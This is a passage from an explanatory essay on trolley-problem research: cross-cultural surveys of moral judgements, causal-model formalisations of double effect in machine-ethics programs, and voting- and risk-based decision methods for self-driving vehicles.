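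Readers may not have accepted the outcomes described in the stories. When asked what would probably happen in reality, some expected Joe's plan to turn out worse than described, and they also rated it as less acceptable. The effect of force remained after a statistical adjustment for these expectations. Greene and colleagues caution that some readers may have disapproved of the plan first and become pessimistic about it afterwards.

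### Other countries and professional philosophers

Students in Göttingen and passers-by in Boston are a narrow sample. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used answers from 70,000 visitors to a website about self-driving cars that also offered the classic dilemmas. Each visitor saw the Switch, Loop and Footbridge Cases in random order and chose what "the man in blue" should do. Averaged over countries, 81 per cent chose turning the trolley in the Switch Case, 72 per cent chose turning it in the Loop Case, and 51 per cent chose pushing the man in the Footbridge Case. The three cases ranked in this order in all 42 countries.

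The nine-point difference between the Switch and Loop Cases does not clearly support double effect. The death is a means only in the Loop Case, but the track also differs, and the danger that the trolley will come back could itself put people off. Greene and colleagues kept the loop in both of their versions and found no difference. The Footbridge Case adds both physical force and a victim who serves as a means, so the drop from 72 to 51 per cent cannot be attributed to either alone.

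The visitors chose to take part. Of the about 20,000 who described their background, three quarters were men, three quarters were younger than 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. The percentages are therefore not estimates for whole populations. Awad and colleagues note that approval of sacrifices like the one on the footbridge has risen over recent decades, which might partly explain why half of this young sample would push.

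Countries differed a good deal in how often people chose the sacrifice. Awad and colleagues link this to relational mobility, or how easily people can form new relationships. Across the 23 countries with data, approval correlated positively with mobility (0.67 for the Switch Case, 0.56 for the Loop Case and 0.64 for the Footbridge Case). Other studies had found that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices. Where friends are hard to replace, voicing that opinion or even holding it may be risky, so the answers may partly reflect what respondents think it is safe to believe.

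Awad and colleagues attribute the shared order to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. The objection is fair, because every country in the sample presumably has a norm against pushing people to their deaths, and that shared norm would produce the same order everywhere. Communities with less internet access might also differ more. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which indigenous people of the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less likely than Canadians to prefer the sacrifice.

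Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the experiments on force and intention in 45 countries, which they grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. They collected data from 27,502 people but excluded 80.6 per cent from the main analysis, often because the person already knew such dilemmas. Personal force lowered approval in every cluster. In the trolley stories, approval fell by 0.59 points on a nine-point scale in the West, 0.85 in the East and 1.10 in the South.

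Among people who did not already know the dilemmas, the combined effect of force and intention was clear only in the West. The researchers measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and treated anything above 10 as strong. The factor was about 150 billion in the West, 9.4 in the South and 0.6 in the East. When they included people who knew the dilemmas, it rose to about 3 million in the South but only 2.9 in the East, which is too little evidence to say whether Eastern participants react to the combination. The researchers had expected stronger effects in collectivist cultures but found no strong association between collectivism and the effects.

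Professional philosophers distinguish the cases more sharply than Awad's visitors did. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 63 per cent said that one ought to throw the switch and 13 per cent that one ought not to. For the footbridge, 22 per cent said that one ought to push the man and 56 per cent that one ought not to. The rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided. Philosophers usually know both cases and the objections to treating them differently, so most of them are unlikely to have overlooked the similarity. However, they may also have spent years defending their first reactions.

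### A choice about mice

All these studies asked people to judge a story. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether such answers predict what people do. After answering hypothetical trolley dilemmas about human victims, 208 participants had to choose whether to let five mice receive an electric shock or give the shock to one mouse instead. Some only imagined this choice, while others stood before what they believed was a working machine, though no mouse was actually shocked.

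People's answers to the dilemmas about humans did not predict what they did about the mice, but did predict some of what they felt and thought while deciding. People were also twice as likely to let the five mice be shocked and spare the single one when the choice was imaginary as when it seemed real.

That difference is the firmer of the two findings, because both groups considered the same choice. The failure to predict is harder to interpret, because someone might sacrifice one mouse to spare five a painful shock and still refuse to kill a person, without being inconsistent. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that Bostyn and colleagues changed both the victims and the harm. They add that they had already published comparisons of real and hypothetical dilemmas in 2014 and 2015.

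The mouse experiment also offered only one way of causing the harm. It had no contrast like the one between the Switch and Footbridge Cases, so it can't show whether the way harm is caused affects what people do as well as what they say.

### Principle or artefact

Philosophers who accept a principle about means or causal order often cite people's judgements in its favour. If those judgements come from something morally irrelevant, the support disappears. The case for discrediting them has three steps:

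1. People condemn the push and approve of the switch because of physical force, or because of where their attention falls.
2. Neither of these could justify treating the two acts differently.
3. The difference in people's judgements is therefore no evidence that the acts differ morally.

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene adds that people are poor at identifying their own reasons. In an experiment he describes, people choosing among identical goods mostly preferred the ones on the right, then explained their choice by features that made no difference. He thinks much moral argument works the same way. People feel that pushing the man is wrong and then look for a respectable reason. Double effect gives them one, whereas most people regard physical force as morally irrelevant. Greene and colleagues therefore ask defenders of double effect whether they would also accept its "shotgun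 marriage" to a doctrine of personal force.

Waldmann and Dieterich gave each student only one version of a story because pilot research had shown that people who read both noticed the similarity and judged them alike. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) discuss experiments in which judging one dilemma often changed the judgement of the next, but not when people read the two in reverse order. If people were simply correcting a mistake once they had seen both cases, the order should not matter. Wiegmann and Waldmann explain the asymmetry by the dilemmas' causal structures and by how people evaluate each dilemma on its own.

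People also don't always drop the distinction when they can compare cases. Awad's visitors saw all three cases and still judged them differently, and in the study by Bago and colleagues the combined effect of force and intention was as large or larger when the analysis included people who already knew the dilemmas. But these comparisons involve pushing, so they show that the judgement is stable, not that it rests on a good reason.

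The defenders' best reply is to the first step. In the 19 stories that Greene and colleagues reanalysed, people distinguished harm as a means from harm as a side effect even without physical force, and force made a difference only when the harm was a means. If people merely disliked pushing, they would also have approved less of pushing that caused harm as a side effect. They seem instead to object to using someone, and to object more strongly when the agent does it with his own muscles. A principle about using people would then explain part of the judgement, and force would exaggerate it.

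Defenders can also question the second step as it applies to attention. Looking at the person an act touches may be how people notice that the act uses him. We would not distrust a witness because she saw a theft only by looking at the thief's hands. In *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning*, Rothfus (2024) tries to make precise the common criticism that consequentialists neglect the moral significance of causal structure, as trolley cases are said to reveal. If causal structure does matter morally, a mind that responds to it is working well. But defenders who reply this way cannot use people's judgements as evidence that causal structure matters, because the dispute is about whether to trust those judgements. They need an independent reason, such as Kamm's idea that some victims are subordinated to others.

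More careful experiments could narrow the disagreement. Engelmann's *The role of causal representations in moral judgment* (2022) argues that psychological theories of moral judgement recognise the importance of causation but aren't explicitly connected to theories of how people reason about causes. *How causal structure, causal strength, and foreseeability affect moral judgments*, by Engelmann and Waldmann, considers all three factors. Experiments need to separate them because a harm at the end of a long causal chain is usually less likely, and so harder to foresee, than one the agent causes directly. If people judge the agent more leniently when the chain is long, they may be responding to the lower risk rather than to the chain itself. *How to weigh lives*, also by Engelmann and Waldmann, offers a computational model of judgements about acts with several outcomes, which researchers can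 use to examine how much of people's answers can be explained by the number of lives at stake alone.

Even a successful debunking would not show whether to give up the judgement about pushing the man or the one about turning the trolley. Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, argues that a deeper understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, which would mean approving of both. His argument requires showing that the wish to save more lives is trustworthy in a way that the reluctance to kill is not. The attention hypothesis would help him, because it implies that people who condemn the push give the five too little weight. Nye suspected that people who approve of turning the trolley make the opposite mistake. The experiments so far have measured how much people approve, and their results are compatible with either mistake.

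## Writing the dilemma as a causal model

A causal model is a way to write down a chain of causes so that people can argue about where a death falls in it and a computer can follow the argument. It consists of variables, each standing for something that may or may not happen, and equations for how each variable depends on the others. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) write the Switch Case with three variables, one for the lever and one for the deaths on each track. Three variables are also enough for the Footbridge and Loop Cases.

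Let T = 1 if the agent acts and T = 0 if he does nothing. Let H1 = 1 if a vehicle hits the one person, and H5 = 1 if the five die. In all three cases H1 = T, because the one person is safe unless the agent acts. The cases differ in the equation for H5.

| Case | Equation for the five | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | H5 = 1 − T | they die unless the agent acts |
| Footbridge | H5 = 1 − H1 | they die unless there is a collision with the man |
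| Loop | H5 = 1 − T × H1 | they die unless the agent turns the trolley and there is a collision with the man |

All three sets of equations give H1 = 0 and H5 = 1 if the agent does nothing, and H1 = 1 and H5 = 0 if he acts. A program that used only these results would have to treat the cases alike, as a consequentialist does.

An intervention separates them. It means setting one variable by hand, ignoring its own equation, and recomputing whatever depends on it. The test for whether the collision is a means keeps T = 1, sets H1 = 0 and recomputes H5, which shows what would have happened if the agent had acted but the trolley had missed the one person. In the Switch Case H5 = 1 − 1 = 0, so the five survive anyway. On the footbridge H5 = 1 − 0 = 1, and on the loop H5 = 1 − 1 × 0 = 1, so the five die in both. The rescue therefore needs the collision on the footbridge and the loop, but not in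 the Switch Case.

We can also keep T = 0 and set H1 = 1, so that something hits the one person although the agent has done nothing. If the large man slipped off the bridge by himself, the five would survive (H5 = 1 − 1 = 0). But if another vehicle hit the man on the loop while the trolley ran straight on, the five would die (H5 = 1 − 0 × 1 = 1), as they would in the Switch Case. The loop therefore resembles the footbridge because the rescue needs the collision, but it also resembles the switch because the trolley has to leave the main track. Double effect depends on the resemblance to the footbridge. The students in Göttingen, who rated the loop almost as highly as an ordinary side track, may have been responding to the resemblance to the switch. The equations represent both resemblances but cannot be used to determine which matters morally.

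They also contain an assumption about the track. With H1 = T, the man on the loop is in no danger until somebody turns the trolley, which is Pruss's asymmetric layout. In his symmetric layout, the trolley would continue round to the man if the five were not there to stop it. Whether it hits the man then depends on whether it has already hit the five, and vice versa. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner exclude models in which two variables depend on each other, because the computer must be able to work out the values in some order. Modelling the symmetric layout therefore requires extra variables for which group the trolley reaches first. So the two layouts differ in causal structure, but this doesn't prove Pruss's claim that they differ morally.

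### The gas and the switch

Equations leave out the subject matter, which is often an advantage. Kamm points out that people might have to decide whether to redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a country town, and the equations for the Switch Case would fit that decision too. But they also fit Foot's Gas Case. Let T = 1 if the hospital makes the gas, and H1 = 1 if the fumes kill the sixth patient. Then H1 = T and H5 = 1 − T, as before. No test on these equations could distinguish the two cases, yet Kamm forbids making the gas and permits throwing the switch.

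We can add a fourth variable, R, which equals 1 if the threat to the five is gone, so H5 = 1 − R in every case. The cases then differ in how R and H1 are related.

| Case | Threat to the five | Harm to the one | Place of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | R = T | H1 = R | downstream of the rescue |
| Footbridge | R = H1 | H1 = T | upstream of the rescue |
| Gas | R = T | H1 = T | separate effect of the act |

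If we keep T = 1 and set R = 0, H1 becomes 0 in the Switch Case, because a trolley that had not left the five would not have reached the workman. In the Gas Case H1 stays at 1, because the fumes would have killed the sixth patient even if the gas had cured nobody. Kamm's principle depends on this difference. The same method groups her Lazy Susan Case with the Switch Case and her Two Trolleys Case with the Gas Case.

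However, the result depends on treating the trolley's departure and the five people being free of it as one variable. Suppose a modeller uses two variables instead, with L = 1 if the trolley leaves the main track and F = 1 if the five are free of it. The equations are then L = T, F = L, H1 = L and H5 = 1 − F. If we keep T = 1 and set F = 0, the workman still dies. Like the gas, the trolley's departure now causes the rescue and the death as separate effects, which puts the Switch Case in the group that Kamm condemns.

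Kamm would say that the modeller has written one fact twice, and her critics would say that the departure *causes* the safety. The equation F = L is the same in either case, since it only states how one value depends on the other. An intervention that sets L = 1 and F = 0 describes a trolley that has gone away from five people and still threatens them, which makes no sense. A careful modeller could take this as a reason to merge the variables. The computer will carry out the intervention anyway, because it only replaces an equation with a number, so someone has to choose between Kamm's view and her critics' before the program runs.

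### How programs detect a means

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) automate the intervention test with a software library called HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents). The user supplies a file that lists the possible actions, any background conditions, the consequences and their equations, the people involved, whom each consequence benefits or harms, and the goal of each action. To find out whether one thing caused another, the program switches the first off and recomputes the second, a method lawyers call the but-for test. In the Switch Case, this gives the same result as the equations above, that the one death is not a means. The program then checks the act against a rule and returns "true" or "false".

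*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) instead models the chain of events. The train moves along numbered sections of track, one section per time step. Five people stand on section 4 of the main track, one person walks on section 3 of the side track, and an onlooker stands on a bridge. The programmer states only what each event requires and what it changes, and never states that pushing the onlooker kills him or saves anyone. A crash, for example, requires the train and some people to be on the same section, and it kills the people and stops the train.

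If the agent pushes the onlooker onto section 2, the train crashes into him and never reaches section 4. In this system, one event *prevents* another if it removes something the other needed, everything else the other needed was in place, and the other did not happen. By this definition, the crash with the onlooker prevents the crash with the five, so the push breaks a rule against causing one bad event that prevents another. If the agent throws the switch, that act itself prevents the crash with the five. The walker dies at time 4, but his death prevents nothing. The program therefore returns throwing the switch as the only permissible choice. If there are five people on the side track and one on the main track, it forbids throwing the switch too, because the harm then exceeds the benefit.

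A third procedure, from *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), describes the situation in logical formulae and removes those that mention the victim. If the rescue no longer follows, what happens to him counts as a means to it. This is close to Thomson's suggestion of imagining that the one person vanishes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated a switch and a push with two people on the main track, counting each death as −1 and requiring a net gain of more than 0.5. The cases took 39 and 38 formulae, and simulating each act took about a second. The switch passed every condition the program checked, and the push failed only the condition about means.

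Removing things is an imprecise method when two events involve the same object. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of hitting a window with a bat. Removing the bat and the window prevents the window from breaking, but so would removing the window alone. They call the definition "far from perfect". They also claim to have produced the first computer simulations of Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect, but they did not simulate the Loop Case, where that doctrine differs from double effect.

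No improvement in these procedures would make a double-effect program forbid the gas, because Foot's objection is to the doctrine itself.

### When something else would have stopped the trolley

The but-for test has a well-known fault when either of two events would have been enough to cause the harm. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, illustrate it with a village that takes its drinking water from a polluted river. A loudspeaker factory and a medicine factory both discharge waste into the lake upstream, and either discharge alone would be too much for the village's treatment plant. When both factories start up, the village loses its water. It would still have lost its water if only one of them had started up, so by this test neither factory caused the harm. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge a similar problem in their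 own program, in the case of a man who is shot when poison is already about to kill him.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a definition of cause that holds some facts fixed. For example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a stone, and Billy would have thrown his if she hadn't. To show that her throw was a cause, they suppose that she doesn't throw and that Billy, as in reality, doesn't either, so the bottle survives. Sarmiento and colleagues object that this imagined world breaks its own rules, since Billy was certain to throw if Suzy didn't. They quote Halpern's own remark that such a step is "sort of violating the way the world works".

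Their own program uses the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set). Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the result. If the factories discharge at the same time, each belongs to its own sufficient set, so both are causes. If the loudspeaker factory starts hours earlier and its waste has already shut off the water, only that factory is a cause.

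This matters for the trolley dilemma because the two tests can give different answers about whether a death is a means. Greene and colleagues put a heavy weight behind the man on the loop, but suppose the man is heavy enough to stop the trolley before it reaches the weight. If we remove him, the weight saves the five, so by the but-for test his death is a side effect. By the NESS test, the collision with him caused the trolley to stop. Both answers are correct, because the but-for test checks whether the rescue depended on the man, while the NESS test checks whether hitting him actually stopped the trolley. The rescue did not depend on him, and the bystander would have turned the trolley just as readily if the man had jumped clear.

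The traditional conditions of double effect give different verdicts here. The bystander need not intend the collision, so he meets the second condition. But the bad effect brings about the good one, which the third condition, read literally, forbids. Berreby and colleagues merge the two conditions into one rule because they think that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. Most people would probably excuse the bystander in this case. If so, a program should check whether the rescue needed the man. A program meant to establish who or what caused a death should use something like the NESS test.

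### What the agent intends

HERA takes the agent's goals from the user's file. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tell their program that the agent ought to save the two people, and the program infers that he intends to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention by what the agent would prefer. Their paper gives the definitions and analyzes how hard they are to compute, but it doesn't include a finished program. The definitions require a causal model, the probabilities the agent assigns and a number for how much he values each possible outcome.

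Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of his act if he would have no reason to prefer that act when the outcome was guaranteed whatever he did. If the five were guaranteed to survive, the bystander would prefer to leave the switch alone, since then nobody would die, so he intends to save them. If instead the workman were guaranteed to die, the bystander would still throw the switch, because otherwise all six would die, so he does not intend the workman's death.

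The full definition has to test several outcomes together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb to kill two people. If one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so checking the deaths one at a time would suggest that he intended neither. The definition therefore takes the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all certain to happen anyway, and counts everything in that set as intended.

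In the loop case, whether the bystander intends the man's death depends on the model's variables. In one version, the trolley hits the man, which both kills him and stops the trolley. The bystander then intends the hit but not the death. In another version, there is no separate variable for the hit, and the death itself stops the trolley, so the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the second version suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is the problem of closeness that Foot raised with the man stuck in the cave. The definition makes the problem precise, but the modeller still solves it by deciding whether to represent the hit and the death with one variable or two.

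They also measure how blameworthy an act is for an outcome, starting from how much more likely the act makes that outcome than an alternative would. If the workman on the spur has a one in five chance of escaping, turning the trolley raises his chance of death from 0 to 0.8, so the degree of blame for his death is 0.8. The degree of blame for the five deaths if the trolley is left alone is 1. The degree is lower if the better alternative would have required a great sacrifice from the agent, so someone who could have saved another person only by dying himself is hardly to blame for letting that person die.

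Despite its name, the degree of blameworthiness does not measure whether an act was wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call a bystander who pulls the lever fully blameworthy for the one death when that death is certain, although most people think he acted reasonably. In Thomson's later view, the bystander with the two-way switch may do nothing, but his degree of blameworthiness for the five deaths would then be 1, since he could have sent the trolley towards the workman without sacrificing anything himself.

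### One model, several rules

Berreby and colleagues designed their system in reaction to an earlier trolley program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. In that program, the programmer labelled each killing as intentional or unintentional by hand. The program therefore did not determine whether a killing was intentional, and every new version of the dilemma needed a new program. Berreby and colleagues wanted the description of the world to be "entirely ethics-free", with the moral rules in a separate layer.

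Sarmiento and colleagues similarly criticize programs in which the death is a built-in effect of pulling the lever. Pulling the lever then looks like shooting someone, and a rule against intrinsically bad acts may forbid it for that reason alone. They would have the lever affect only the trolley's movement and have the program compute whom the trolley hits. Other programs compare who was alive before and after the act. If a hitman shoots one of the workmen just before the trolley turns, such a program attributes that death to the person at the switch. The short equation H1 = T has the first fault, which is harmless with three variables but would cause problems in a larger model.

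Most of the later systems also separate the causal model from the moral rule. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* describes separate modules for actions, causes and ethics. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes a system in which one component tracks how actions change the environment and another uses that record to trace what each action caused. In HERA, each moral principle is a formula that the program checks against the model, so the user can change the principle without changing the model. The choice of principle matters in Lindner and Bentzen's examples, which use two readings of a Kantian rule that whoever an act treats as a means must also benefit from its goal. On the narrow reading, an act treats people as a means only if what happens to them helps to bring the goal about. On the wide reading, it does so whenever it directly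 affects them.

| Act | Double effect | Kantian rule, narrow reading | Kantian rule, wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing the switch | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Amputating one's own leg to survive | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Giving Alice flowers only so that Celia enjoys seeing her pleased | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |

The wide reading forbids pulling the switch because the act directly affects the workman and its goal does not benefit him. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to the modeller.

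Some of these verdicts are hard to accept, and the amputation shows why it helps to be able to change a rule separately. Double effect, taken strictly, never allows a bad means to a good end, even when the agent himself suffers the harm. To allow for self-sacrifice, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, make an exception if the agent knows that the bad effects fall only on himself. That exception would not help with an example in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), which restates HERA's tests for a house where turning on the lights counts as −1 and people's safety as +10. If people can escape some danger only with the lights on, a strict ban on bad means forbids turning them on. The paper also describes a system called Juno, which, like HERA, accepts several ethical theories.

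A user can also stop before applying any rule. In a sample session, Lindner and Bentzen use HERA to check first whether an act treats a man called Bob as a means, then whether it treats him as an end, and only then whether the Kantian rule permits it. They hope to build such judgements into robots and self-driving cars, but also suggest using the program to compare moral views on a difficult case to help people discuss it. For the trolley, the program could show that the five would survive even if the workman did, and leave the moral judgement to the user.

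These models are not completely "ethics-free". HERA's file records whom each consequence benefits or harms and what the agent's goal is. Berreby and colleagues count an event as undesirable if it violates a right, so somebody has to list the rights. These entries are easy to find and remove, unlike moral judgements hidden in the choice of variables. People disagree about whether even a purely causal description can avoid such judgements.

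Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want to add their double-effect layer to systems that other people have built, including neural networks. The layer could check such a system only if the system disclosed what it intends and which acts it treats as forbidden. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Nobody could tell which car complies by watching them move. The layer therefore can't check a system that reveals only its actions, and asking the system to state its intentions means trusting its answer.

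*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) notes that HERA also relies on a person to write the causal model in advance, and that an agent using HERA cannot revise the model when circumstances change. If the workman in Foot's tunnel finds a foothold in the wall, the program will keep predicting his death until someone adds the foothold to the equations.

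## Self-driving vehicles built to choose

A self-driving vehicle's software has to predict where everyone nearby will be in the next few seconds and then act. It has to do this even if nobody has written a causal model of the situation or decided which moral rule the software should follow.

### Why braking is a choice too

A vehicle's software cannot abstain the way the bystander in the Switch Case can by leaving the lever alone. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many possible paths, scores them, follows the best one for a moment and then starts again. Braking hard in the same lane is one of those paths, so if the vehicle brakes but is going too fast to stop, it hits the people ahead because its software selected that path.

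A manufacturer could program its vehicles always to brake in lane and never to swerve. Other road users can predict this behaviour, engineers can test it, and it protects people on the pavement. But like any other policy, it will harm some people, in this case those in the lane and sometimes those in the car behind.

The vehicle resembles Foot's driver more than Thomson's bystander because it runs somebody over whichever path it takes. The distinction between killing and letting die therefore gives it no reason to stay in its lane. The distinction between means and side effects rarely helps either. If a car swerves away from five people and kills a pedestrian, the death is a side effect, as in the Switch Case. An exception, similar to the Footbridge Case, would be a car that could stop a runaway lorry only by shunting a smaller car into the lorry's path. Researchers on self-driving vehicles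 have mostly ignored such cases and asked how many people each path endangers, how badly, and who they are.

### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) studied what the public wants self-driving vehicles to do when a crash is unavoidable. Their website, the Moral Machine, showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

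Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 character types that included babies in strollers, doctors, criminals and dogs. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: men or women, young or elderly, fit or overweight, higher or lower social status, humans or pets, and more or fewer characters. The program also varied at random which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site went online in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

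The researchers calculated how much more likely visitors were to spare characters with a given attribute than characters with the opposite one, averaging over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the elderly. For age, the difference in probability was 0.49. Since one of the two groups has to die, visitors spared the young about three times out of four. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people, people of higher status and pedestrians crossing legally. They were less likely to spare the criminal than any other character except the cat.

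Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some countries under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. People in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the greater number, and people in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

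The researchers warn policymakers not to treat these answers as conclusive evidence of what societies want, because visitors chose to take part. The dilemmas also assume certainty about whom the car will hit and that everyone it hits will die. Visitors who think a car should ignore age and sex can express that opinion only through the pattern of their answers, for example by always letting the car go straight on. And since every dilemma was a choice between staying on course and swerving, the results can't show whether people would let a car use somebody as a means.

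### From a survey to a vote

The site's purpose was to learn how people judge such dilemmas. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, saw that the same answers could be used to make the decision automatically. Philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on the right principles, so they propose to let a vehicle follow the public's preferences instead. Their method has four steps:

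1. Collect choices between pairs of options. They had 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine.
2. Use each visitor's choices to estimate how he would choose between any two options.
3. Combine the estimates into a single model of the whole electorate.
4. When a vehicle meets a dilemma, apply a voting rule to that model and carry out the winning option.

The vehicle would take the last step only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

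In the second step, the program describes each option by 23 features of its victims: how many there are of each of the 20 types, how many there are in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. A voter's model gives each feature a weight, and an option's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the model adds some random variation to every score. The probability that the voter chooses option *x* over option *z* is then

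Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*)),

where *β* is the list of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a voter cares only about the number of deaths and gives each one a weight of −0.5. Killing one person scores −0.5 and killing five scores −2.5. The difference is 2, and Φ(2) is about 0.98, so the model predicts that this voter would almost always choose the single death. For a real voter, the program looks for the weights that make his actual answers most probable.

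A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models. The third step therefore replaces them in advance with one model, whose weights are the averages of everyone's weights. In the fourth step, the car uses these weights to score each option and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for the electorate this model describes, any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support would accept the same winner, so the car never has to count votes. But that electorate may differ from the million people who answered.

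The researchers tested for this difference on 3,000 dilemmas by comparing the average model's choice with a simulated vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. The researchers call this figure accuracy, but it measures only how often the average model matches the simulated vote. It does not show that the chosen option is morally right, or even that the individual models represent the voters faithfully. The average visitor answered about 14 dilemmas, which is too few to estimate 23 weights reliably. In a simulation with only 10 weights, where the researchers knew the true answers, the method picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent of the time with 100. The researchers report that later work improved the models by assuming that voters' weights come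 from a common distribution.

### What averaging does to disagreement

Averaging weights gives people with extreme views more influence than a vote would. For example, three voters might be deciding for a car that must kill either two adults or one child. Two of them give every death a weight of −2, so they would save the two adults. The third gives an adult's death −2 and a child's −14, so he would save the child. The average weights are −2 for an adult and −6 for a child. Killing the adults therefore scores −4 and killing the child −6, so the car kills the adults, although two of the three voters would almost certainly save them. The high agreement in the test suggests that this rarely happened with the Moral Machine data. It would matter more if voters knew how the system worked, because anyone could gain influence by exaggerating his views.

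*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises a different worry, that a minority may lose more than its fair share of disputes. Suppose 60 per cent of voters share one set of weights on two features and 40 per cent share another, and each set is drawn as an arrow of the same length. Averaging produces a third arrow between them, closer to the majority's. If the two groups' arrows are at right angles, and their disputes are spread evenly over the possible directions, the minority gets its way in about 37 per cent of disputes. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, so that the groups disagree about nearly everything, its share falls to about 26 per cent. The minority therefore wins a smaller share of disputes as the groups' views move further apart. The paper argues that the problems with averaging would remain if people within each group also differed.

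Counting votes directly has its own difficulty, because the majority's preferences can go round in a circle, like those of Otsuka's rescuer with the three pills. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Giving each option a single score rules out such circles, which is one attraction of averaging. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the voting approach to a wider range of rules, with applications from failing brakes to the order of patients in kidney exchanges.

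*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that a survey shows only what people prefer, while the designers of a moral machine presumably want to know whether it is moral. No voting rule can answer this objection. If respondents in a region are biased against some group, the vehicle will be too. Most voters are also not the people in the road, and what spectators would like to happen to someone is a poor measure of how well off that person will be. This weakens the reply, based on a view some consequentialists hold, that satisfying the most preferences is itself the moral aim. Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can make "credible" decisions. They also concede that it is contentious to let gender and profession determine who lives, and that the options include no information about probabilities or degrees of harm.

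There is no public evidence that any vehicle on the road uses such a vote. The method's practical use has been in charity, where some of the same researchers applied it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that decides which of several hundred organisations should receive each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. Unlike most visitors to the Moral Machine, these voters knew the work and would live with the results.

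### Planners that distribute risk

Geisslinger and colleagues start from decisions a vehicle makes all the time. A car that overtakes a cyclist closely puts the cyclist at risk, while moving further out shifts the risk to the car itself and oncoming traffic. Probably nobody will be hurt either way, but the car's position divides the risk between them. The team's planner calculates this division for every path and takes it into account when choosing one.

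The planner defines a person's risk on a path as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network that predicts where other road users will go provides the probability. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed, which depends on the masses involved. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. A car that minimised only its passengers' risk would therefore be dangerous to everyone outside it. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to build such cars, since their customers are the passengers.

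In choosing a path, the planner first sets aside any path whose risk exceeds a maximum, unless no other is available. If overtaking the cyclist would be too dangerous, the car stays behind. Among the acceptable paths, it weighs risk against speed and comfort. When no acceptable path remains, it considers only risk, which it scores on four principles:

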